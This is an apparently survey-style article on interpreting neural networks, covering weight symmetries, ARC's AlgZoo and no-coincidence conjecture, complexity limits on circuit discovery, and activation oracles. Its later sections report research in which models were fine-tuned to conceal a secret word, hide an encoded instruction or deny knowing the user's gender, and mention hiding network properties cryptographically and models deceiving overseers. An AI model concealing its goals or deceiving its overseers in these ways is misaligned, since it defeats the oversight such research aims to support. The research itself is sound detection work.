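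| Network | Weights into the three units | Weights out | Units for (5, 2) | Output for (5, 2) | Output for (−1, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1, 1, −1 | 3, 2, 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Units reordered | (0, −1), (1, −1), (0, 1) | −1, 1, 1 | 0, 3, 2 | 5 | −1 |
| First unit rescaled | (2, −2), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0.5, 1, −1 | 6, 2, 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Inputs a and b exchanged | (−1, 1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 1, 1, −1 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | −1 |
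| One sign changed | (1, −1), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 0 | 5 | 7 |

Exchanging a and b does more than reorder or rescale. The network still returns the larger number, but it now starts from a and adds any amount by which b exceeds a. An explanation faithful to the original network is wrong about this one, even though no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two networks. The last network, by contrast, computes a different function, although eight of its nine weights match the original and it gives the right answer whenever b is positive.

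Comparing two networks weight by weight is therefore a poor way to tell whether they do the same thing. An observer can correct for rescaling fairly easily, by scaling each unit until a chosen weight is 1 or −1, and can often match up the units of small networks. These steps remove meaningless differences between the weights, but the observer still has to find out what the weights do.

### Complete access, incomplete understanding

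Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. It was used in early home computers such as the Apple I and, in a virtually identical version, in an Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulator computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. It is accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which Jonas and Kording treated as the chip's behaviours.

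In one experiment, Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to part of a brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. The transistors implement simple functions such as adding, and none of them is specific to a game, so they call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip has a *Donkey Kong* transistor. In another analysis, an algorithm sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type.

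They also looked at when individual transistors switch on, how the activity of different transistors is related, and recordings of the whole chip. The methods found real patterns, but none led to the account that electrical engineering students learn. In that account, the processor repeats a cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, uses an arithmetic unit to combine numbers held in small stores called registers, and puts the result back in a register or in memory.

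The study reveals more about the methods than about the limits of understanding, because a good account of the chip already existed. Jonas and Kording accept that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. Neural network researchers can also run finer experiments, such as copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. But the chip should have been easy to understand in other ways, because it is deterministic and its designers divided it into parts with separate jobs. Training isn't designed to divide a network this way.

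A much smaller trained network can be harder to understand than the chip. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group, released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three whose task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They take in one number at a time and update hidden units that use the same ReLU function as the small network.

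By ARC's unusual standard, an explanation of such a network must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its structure rather than from trying it on examples. ARC compares the estimate's error with that of random testing that uses the same amount of computation. A stricter ARC test, called surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, the surprise of each fact the explainer had to check and any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. A yes-or-no check with even odds adds one bit. ARC considers the network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

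| Numbers in the sequence | Hidden units | Weights | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Fully |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly |

For the network with 10 weights, ARC rescaled the hidden units so that the weights from the input were 1 and −1. It then divided all pairs of numbers into six regions where the difference between the network's two outputs is a simple linear formula. In four regions, the formula always has the right sign. In the other two, the formula's two coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network gives the wrong answer for a sliver of pairs. The size of the sliver implies about one error in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The checks take 14 bits for the weights, 4 bits for the four regions and 22 bits for the two near-equalities.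 The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training had to do.

Checking every region is hopeless for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. With 32 weights, ARC got by with the help of approximate symmetries. With 432, it looked for hidden units that had recognisable jobs. One unit roughly holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. The proof uses an identity that also describes h1 in the small network:

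```
ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b
```

Three more units hold similar maxima, though two of these maxima leave out one particular earlier number. That makes only 5 units out of 16, and most of the other 11 have denser connections that ARC could not untangle. ARC used the idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units, which is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained network. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to the ones in this design, so it knows only part of how the trained network does the task.

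ARC's standard is arguably too strict, since many people would say they understood a network without being able to derive its accuracy. With most of its units unexplained, the network with 432 weights would fail a looser standard too. Other people have since taken up ARC's challenge and described more of the units, so the gap may not last. But size alone does not determine how hard a system is to understand, since the chip has about eight times as many transistors as this network has weights, and undergraduates learn how it works.

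ARC is not sure its aim should count as interpretability. It wants an algorithm that uses a network's weights to reliably estimate what the network will do, and nobody would necessarily have to understand the steps in between.

### Whether there is always a compact description

ARC may eventually find a short account of the remaining units, but one may not exist. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think the lack of one could be normal for networks that do complicated things. The code that defines an object-recognition network and its training fits in fewer than 100 lines, and students can learn it in a course. But the trained network has millions of weights, and people who can inspect all of them still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Erasmus and colleagues would answer that the weights already explain each output, but Lillicrap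 and Kording are asking about understanding, which they argue has so far required a compact description.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with two games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. They estimate that Go has around 10^1600 reasonably likely games, so a rule that eliminated half of them would hardly help. Authors have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, without much success. Any small set of rules leaves out others that still matter a lot, so someone who followed only a short summary of a strong player's knowledge would play worse than that player.

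Lillicrap and Kording trace the problem to the world the networks learn from. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. These facts do not follow from a few principles, so a system that knows them has to store them. They cite evidence from 2019 that researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. People could not understand the smaller networks either.

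A few quantities such as temperature and pressure describe a gas very well without tracking every atom. Lillicrap and Kording argue that brains are different, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime. They accept that a rough summary can help with prediction, but claim that no such summary could itself perform a task whose details come from a complicated world. This leaves much room for partial understanding. For example, the owner of a Go program may only want to know whether it will ever resign a winning position, and the answer might be short.

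What a network has learned does not always have a compact description. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2^(n−9) strings that are at least 10 digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 can be described with at least 10 fewer digits. If somebody trains a network to reproduce the results of a million coin tosses, an exact account of what it has learned will almost certainly need close to a million digits.

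Networks that do well on new inputs are more promising because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, they must have picked up regularities. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to do well on new ones. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time, as if it had replaced memorised cases with a more general rule. This is good evidence that training can produce something more compressible. The result may still be too long for a person to follow, however, and a network that has learned about balloons will still have many separate facts to store.

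Lillicrap and Kording advise studying how networks learn. The architecture, the learning rule and the measure of error are all compact, and knowing them lets people build new systems and improve old ones. But what a network learns also depends on its training data, which can be very large. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether scientists must include all of ImageNet in their description of how vision works, and suggests that the sets of weights that perform well may share essential properties that could be described more briefly. A more serious problem is that knowing how a network was trained explains very little about a particular output, such as why the classifier called a patient's tissue dense.

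They also propose that a useful description of a trained network should let programmers write a powerful network directly, without training one. ARC's handmade network with 22 hidden units passes this test on a small scale. But ARC built it without understanding most of the trained network, so passing the test seems to show that someone understands the task rather than the trained network.

How short a description has to be also depends on who will use it. A person may want just three rules, while a program can easily store 100,000 numbers. Lillicrap and Kording briefly raise the possibility that humans can never understand a network trained on a complex task but that "potential super-human entities" built with future AI could. Complexity theorists have proved that some questions about a network's internals are computationally hard even for an observer who has every weight, so more memory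 would not remove every obstacle.

### How far reverse engineering had come by 2026

Nobody has fully explained how a large language model works. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn "but not what they learn". They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how models do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

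Researchers have had more success with parts of models. In the mid-2010s they inspected neurons largely by hand and found that the early layers of image networks detected edges and that some neurons in text networks tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Later researchers looked for circuits, groups of connected components that together carry out a recognisable operation. One well-known circuit helps a language model finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Another type of component, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. ARC also mentions attempts to fully explain small networks that add numbers in clock arithmetic or check whether brackets balance.

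Single neurons are hard to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a very large dictionary. They hope that each entry, or "feature", stands for one thing. By mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of weights. It produces many candidate features, but Barez and colleagues list several known problems with them. Some features never become active, some duplicate each other, and some split into narrower ones. Training the autoencoder again from a different random starting point can also produce different features, which makes it harder to believe that the dictionary simply records what was in the model.

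A list of features falls short of explaining how the model uses them. The open problems in the survey include incompleteness and the difficulty of scaling up, and Barez and colleagues say it is not clear that current methods are sufficient for the failures that matter most for safety, such as a model that deceives its overseers. The field has partly split over how to respond. "Ambitious" researchers still aim for a complete account of the mechanism, while "pragmatic" ones seek partial understanding that helps with a particular task, such as detecting or correcting a bad behaviour. ARC is on the ambitious side and thinks the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. It thinks researchers probably won't fully understand a model with billions of weights until they can easily understand one with a few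 hundred.

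## How an observer's computing power and knowledge limit what it can read

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines opacity relative to an agent and a time. The definition is for computer simulations, whose results scientists often use without being able to follow the computation. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature prevents X from knowing all of them.

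The small network that returns the larger of two numbers is opaque to someone who has just received its nine weights. After an hour, they may notice that h2 − h3 always equals b, and the network may no longer be opaque to them. Essential opacity doesn't go away with study. A network with a trillion weights performs roughly a trillion multiplications to produce one word, and a person checking one per second would need more than 30,000 years to check them all. Humphreys calls it "a philosophical fantasy" to suggest that people could in principle work out a simulation without computers. He thinks the question is usually what an agent can do in practice.

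An AI that can record and compare a trillion numbers doesn't face the same limit. Humphreys says he finds fully automated science more interesting philosophically, but he writes only about science that people do with the help of machines, because he expects that to continue in the near term.

Speed and memory would not make every process transparent, however. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water, and asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape it produced. An observer with the whole tape knows every individual step of the process, but can still miss what matters if the relevant elements include patterns such as turbulence. Humphreys says only that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process.

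An agent's "nature" is also hard to define when the agent is an AI, because its developers can give it more memory, better tools or further training. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. This view seems to suit an AI observer better, but it requires a way to measure the degree of opacity.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure how much an observer with limited abilities can get out of data:

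```
I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)
```

Y is what the observer wants to predict, X is what it gets to see, and V is the set of prediction rules it can use. Each rule gives a probability to every possible value of Y. The surprise is −log₂ of the probability the rule gave to the actual value, which is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for one half and 2 bits for one quarter. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that rules in V can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, given X. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity with no input. The usable information I_V is the difference, H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X), which is how much seeing X reduces the observer's average surprise. If V contains every possible rule, I_V equals Claude Shannon's mutual information, which doesn't account for how much computation a prediction takes.

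Suppose X consists of two random bits, x₁ and x₂, and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The four possible pairs are equally likely, and Y is 1 for two of them. Without X, any observer's best prediction is therefore a probability of one half that Y is 1, which gives a surprise of 1 bit.

One observer can use only linear rules. It computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c, and a fixed S-shaped curve turns the score into a probability that Y is 1. A score of 0 gives a probability of one half. For the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), where Y is 0, the scores are c and w₁ + w₂ + c. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), where Y is 1, they are w₁ + c and w₂ + c. In each case the two scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so the average score is the same whether Y is 0 or 1, whatever weights the observer picks. Any confidence that improves the prediction for one pair worsens the predictions for the others by at least as much in total.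 The best linear rule therefore gives a probability of one half whatever the bits are, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Another observer can also multiply the bits together. It computes x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which always equals Y, and gets 1 − 0 = 1 bit from the same data.

Suppose we add a third feature, x₃, equal to Y. The linear observer can then bring its surprise arbitrarily close to 0 by putting a large enough weight on x₃ and ignoring the other features.

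| Observer | Usable information in x₁ and x₂ | After adding Y as a feature | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rules only | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Can combine the bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

This is one precise sense in which explanation helps the weaker observer. The invented scores for I_A, Ciatto and colleagues' interpretability function, showed the same pattern, but here the gain has a unit. Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate usable information reliably from a sample if V is not too rich.

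A network can do the work of adding the feature. Two ReLU units are enough:

```
g1 = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
g2 = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
Y  = g1 − 2 × g2
```

For (1, 1), g1 is 2 and g2 is 1, so the result is correctly 0. A linear observer that gets no usable information about Y from the inputs can get the full bit from the activations g1 and g2, even though the network computed both from the inputs alone. Shannon's mutual information can't reflect this gain, because computing on the inputs never increases their mutual information with Y. The stronger observer finds Y just as easily in the raw inputs, so its success with the activations wouldn't show that the network had computed Y. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* points out that an activation can also encode something in a form that a linear observer cannot use.

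The result depends heavily on the exact choice of V. If the linear observer could also set a cut-off for its score and assign any probability to each side, it could predict 0 with certainty for (0, 0) and give 1 a probability of two thirds for the other three pairs. It would then get about 0.31 bits instead of 0. A more capable observer also doesn't always gain more. For example, an observer that can only assign probabilities of 90% or 10% predicts a fair coin toss with an average surprise of about 1.74 bits, which falls to 0.15 bits if it sees the result first. It gains about 1.58 bits, more than the 1 bit that an observer with every possible rule would gain, because seeing the result also makes up for its overconfidence.

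These are averages, so an explanation that helps on average can still mislead in a particular case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, which is negative when the observer would have done better without X.

What an observer can read depends on its knowledge as well as its computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. An observer with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so by Shannon's measure encryption loses no information. For a realistic reader, the encrypted text contains almost no usable information about the sender's plans, and decrypting it creates some. But decryption is fast for anyone who has the key. A laptop could run the right rule even if its owner doesn't know which rule that is. If V contains every rule the laptop can run, it includes that one, and the formula will count information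 that the owner has no way of getting. V should therefore contain only rules that the observer could plausibly find.

### Rice's theorem

Some questions about programs are beyond any observer that is itself a computer program. According to Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none have.

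The proof can start from Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, that no program can determine for every program P whether P eventually stops. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program always returns the larger of its two inputs. For any P, we could write a program Q that first runs P and then returns the larger of Q's own inputs. Q always returns the larger input if P stops, and never returns anything if P runs forever. We could then find out whether P stops by running the checker on Q, so no such checker can exist.

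The theorem covers the common models of computation (*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2024). It rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out settling a particular case (*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, 2024). The proof that the small network returns the larger number settles one such case.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to a finite network. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) notes that a feed-forward network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of operations, and so does a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps. If such a network has n binary inputs, an observer can settle any question about its behaviour by trying all 2^n input combinations. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) uses the theorem to prove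 that no program can reverse engineer every system of a certain kind, but the proof requires systems with infinitely many possible states.

Trying every input is rarely practical. A network with 300 binary inputs has about 2 × 10^90 possible input combinations, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. For finite networks, the useful question is how much computation an answer takes. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* credits Borchert and Stephan with proposing a finite counterpart of Rice's theorem along these lines, about circuits of logical operations instead of programs.

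### How hard it is to explain a decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. Its example is an imagined journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, such as deleting two formulas. They might also ask which features, perhaps length and font size, were enough for rejection regardless of the rest of the paper, or what share of papers with some feature, such as not citing the journal, get accepted.

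Barceló and colleagues treat each feature as a yes-or-no input and classify the questions by standard measures of difficulty. A problem is in P if an efficient algorithm solves it, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem in NP, a proposed solution can be checked efficiently, but there may be no efficient way to find one. For a problem in coNP, a "no" answer can be checked efficiently, for example with a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", where even checking a proposed choice can be hard. #P contains problems of counting solutions. The hardest problems in a class are called "complete". Almost all experts believe that the complete problems in NP, coNP, Σ₂ᵖ and #P have no efficient algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

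| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams (include trees) | Network with no hidden layer | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k features reverse it? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Are some k of its features enough to settle it? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Are these particular features enough? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other features lead to acceptance? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

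On this evidence, the common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret than trees or linear models is mostly right. But although a clerk can follow a tree's decision for any one applicant, finding the smallest set of facts that settles the decision is hard if the tree is large. Counting is as hard for the simple network as for the deep one, though Barceló and colleagues show that one can efficiently approximate the simple network's count.

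Networks are hard in this sense because they can compute any logical formula. For bits, ReLU(1 − x) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it acts as "not". ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only when both bits are 1, so it acts as "and". With these two, an algorithm can efficiently convert any formula into a network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. If the network outputs 0 on some input, deciding whether any change to that input would make it output 1 means deciding whether the formula can ever be true. This problem is called satisfiability, and it is NP-complete.

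Barceló and colleagues also show that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. The result depends on an unproven assumption and applies to networks with a limit on the number of digits in each weight.

Some researchers call one class of models more interpretable than another if a question is less complex to answer for it, but they don't claim that this is the right definition. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) uses the word in much the same way, calling a model interpretable if an algorithm can compute an explanation of it efficiently. No person has to understand the explanation, so the definition applies unchanged to an AI observer.

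### How hard it is to find a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask questions about a network's internals similar to those Barceló and colleagues ask about inputs. One problem they study is finding a sufficient circuit, a set of units that gives the same output as the whole network when all other units are removed.

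In the small network, h2 alone is sufficient for (2, 5), because h1 and h3 are both zero. For (5, 2) the smallest sufficient circuit is h1 and h2, and for (−1, −4) it is h1 and h3. A circuit that is sufficient for every pair needs all three units. An observer can find these circuits by trying all eight sets of units, but a network with 1,000 units has about 10^301 sets, which is too many to try.

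Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit of limited size is NP-complete for a single input. It is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs, because the same units have to work in every case. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit is small, and accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest doesn't make it easier in general. They get similar results for finding a few units whose removal changes the output, and for finding a few whose activations, copied from a run on another input, would produce that input's output.

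Efficient algorithms can answer some less demanding questions. They can find units that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, and what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit is sufficient for a given input and contains at least one unit that the observer knows is necessary, but it may also contain units that do nothing.

A simple way to find such a circuit is to remove units one at a time until the output changes. For (2, 5), removing h1 has no effect, and then removing h2 changes the output from 5 to 0. The circuit is therefore h2 and h3. The observer has learned that h2 is essential to this circuit but hasn't discovered that h3 is superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automated method, which also removes components one by one, succeeds partly because it finds circuits of this kind. They say this would also explain why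 the circuits it finds often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

### What worst-case hardness shows

If the usual assumptions are correct, these results rule out any algorithm that answers the hard questions efficiently and correctly for every network. This applies to an AI as much as to a person. If the time a search takes doubles with each extra unit, a computer a thousand times faster can only handle about ten more units in the same time.

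The results don't show that any particular trained network is hard to read. The hard cases in the proofs are networks built from formulas or other difficult problems, and training may never produce similar ones. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet existing programs solve many large practical instances of it. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit questions about single inputs into satisfiability problems so that these programs can solve them.

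Adolfi and colleagues are more pessimistic. They accept that trained networks could have internal structure that makes circuits easier to find, but say the evidence so far "speaks against this". They note that current methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't behave like the network. This is fairly weak support, because poor methods would give the same results even if circuits were easy to find.

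An algorithm whose steps grow with the cube of the number of weights counts as efficient, but it would need 10^36 steps for a network with a trillion weights. A problem that is hard in general may also be manageable for a particular network.

Hard cases can be built deliberately. Under standard assumptions, cryptographic constructions can hide a property of a network from any efficient reader of its weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses whether a model could contain two very different mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart. It gives some reasons to think this is possible in theory, but acknowledges that a contrived example might interest only theorists.

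### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that whenever a network does something remarkable, there is a reason that an observer could check. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if nobody had a proof.

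To turn this into a claim one could prove or refute, ARC uses reversible circuits, which apply simple operations to bits and never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit C has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

A circuit would be very unlikely to have this property by chance. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and if C behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a chance of about 1 in 2^n of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The probability that none does is roughly:

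```
(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)
```

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. A random shuffle would send about a thousand of them to outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the probability that it would send none is around 10^−445. Yet some circuits do send none, such as a circuit that flips every bit. It turns the final ten zeros into ones, which completely explains why none of these outputs end in ten zeros.

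ARC conjectures that there is an efficient program V, the verifier, which receives a circuit C and a text π, and for which two things are true:

- for every circuit with the property P, there is a reasonably short π that makes V accept
- for 99% of random circuits, no π makes V accept

Here π serves as the explanation. It is weaker than a proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the others. Only 2^n different inputs to the scrambled part then matter, and the chance that none of them gives an output ending in n zeros is about 1/e, or 37%. If one of these circuits has the property, the unchanged bits are enough to make that unsurprising. V has to accept the circuit on that basis, so it will also accept similar circuits that lack the property.

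The 99% is essential because if V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists don't believe. Deciding whether a circuit has the property is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can never be true. For any formula, one can build a reversible circuit that leaves its input (x, y, z) unchanged if x makes the formula true and flips every bit of z otherwise. An input that ends in zeros then gives an output that ends in zeros only if x makes the formula true, so the circuit has the property exactly when the formula can never be true. Many theoretical computer scientists expect the 99% version to be false too.

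ARC wants such explanations because a trained network's good performance on its training data is also something a random network would almost never show. It doesn't need people to understand the explanations, because it thinks it unsafe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety. It hopes algorithms can use the explanations to detect when a network is behaving unusually or to estimate the risk of rare failures. ARC says that if the conjecture proved false, it might lose faith that networks are explainable in this sense and change direction.

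Random circuits are very different from trained networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a slightly closer substitute, very wide neural networks with random weights. They prove that the outputs of such networks are nearly independent of one another, as the argument about chance requires, exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU fails this condition because it is never negative, but subtracting a constant from it fixes this. ARC has since proposed a related conjecture, which the talk *Low probability estimation* calls the matching sampling principle. It holds that an algorithm using a network's structure should be able to estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can, which is close to the standard ARC set for its AlgZoo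 networks.

The no-coincidence conjecture, if true, guarantees only that an explanation exists and that V can check it efficiently. Finding the explanation could be as hard as any of the searches that Adolfi and colleagues describe. A weak observer might therefore check an explanation that only a much stronger observer, or whoever built the circuit, could supply.

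## AI models trained to read the internals of other models

Researchers often fit a linear probe to find out what a model's activations contain. A probe is a simple rule that uses the activations to answer one question, such as whether the model is processing a true statement. This simplicity limits what a probe can detect, and every new question needs a new probe. Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in words.

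Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, named the task of answering questions about a model's activations and proposed a way to train for it. They argued that most interpretability methods produce circuits, vectors or single scores, which a person still has to interpret. They fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers, much as others train models on images paired with questions. Their data came from synthetic conversations in which the target model had standing instructions in its system prompt, such as to talk like a pirate. A typical question was "What is the assistant's tone?"

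A year later, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models of this kind on a much wider range of questions in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about a target model's activations, including questions quite unlike those it was trained on.

### How an activation oracle works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for every token. The layers also mix information about earlier tokens into each token's vector. Reading a model with an oracle takes four steps.

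1. Run the target model on a prompt, such as a film review, and record the vectors of some tokens at one layer, usually halfway up the stack.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer's number, a placeholder for each recorded vector, and a question. The placeholders are question marks.
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each recorded vector to the oracle's own vector at the matching placeholder.
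4. Let the oracle's remaining layers run as usual and write an answer.

With three recorded vectors, the oracle's prompt could be:

```
Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?
```

The addition in the third step includes a correction for size:

```
h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|
```

Here h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, v is the recorded vector, and the bars stand for a vector's length. If h = (3, 4), its length is 5. If v = (0, 20), dividing it by its length gives (0, 1), so h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Without this rescaling, a long recorded vector would dominate the sum. Pan and colleagues had replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing h at the second layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

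The correction also discards the length of v. The small network that returns the larger of two numbers has hidden values (3, 2, 0) for the inputs (5, 2) and (6, 4, 0) for (10, 4). These vectors point in the same direction, so an oracle given the corrected vectors could not distinguish an output of 5 from an output of 10. This may rarely matter in a language model, whose vectors have enough entries to encode quantities in their direction.

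The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, so its layers already work with vectors like the target's. For three open-weight models, Karvonen and colleagues kept the copy's weights fixed and trained a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two much smaller matrices to each weight matrix. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this means training about 524,000 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. For a model with 8 billion weights, the training took 10 hours on one high-end processor.

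The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Training task | Typical question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | What is the assistant's tone? | 64,000 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text, from seven datasets | Is this statement true? | 336,000 |
| Nearby text | Which tokens came just before or after these? | 600,000 |

The third task needs no human labels, because any text already contains the answers. In tests on one model, adding this task improved most scores even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

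### What the oracles recovered

In the more demanding tests, the prompt did not contain the answer. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that another group had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. They asked each model for the word, recorded its activations and then asked the oracle to identify the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. A second set of models followed an encoded instruction while concealing it, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. A third set had information about the user's gender but denied having it. The oracle named the gender correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

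These scores also show the limits of white-box access. On one of the three tasks, a method that did not look inside the model beat the oracle. The best such method started the user's message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

In another test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, with favourite foods, sports and other attributes assigned at random. They then gave a model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for one of that person's attributes, such as their favourite food. The oracles for open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without the oracle training. The one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but each oracle was a copy of the model from before it learned the biographies. The answers were in neither the prompt nor the oracle's weights,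 so any success beyond lucky guessing had to come from the activations.

The fine-tuned models answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly, but only about 55% of the time when the same question required a yes-or-no answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not firmly encode the facts, which would limit what any reader could recover.

The researchers also tested whether an oracle could tell what fine-tuning had changed. They fine-tuned copies of two models, each on risky financial advice, reckless suggestions about extreme sports or bad medical advice, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. They then asked the original and fine-tuned models for the same harmless joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one model's activations from the other's. The oracle described the difference. An AI agent based on GPT-5, which could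 also question both models, read ten of these descriptions and said what it thought the fine-tuning had been about.

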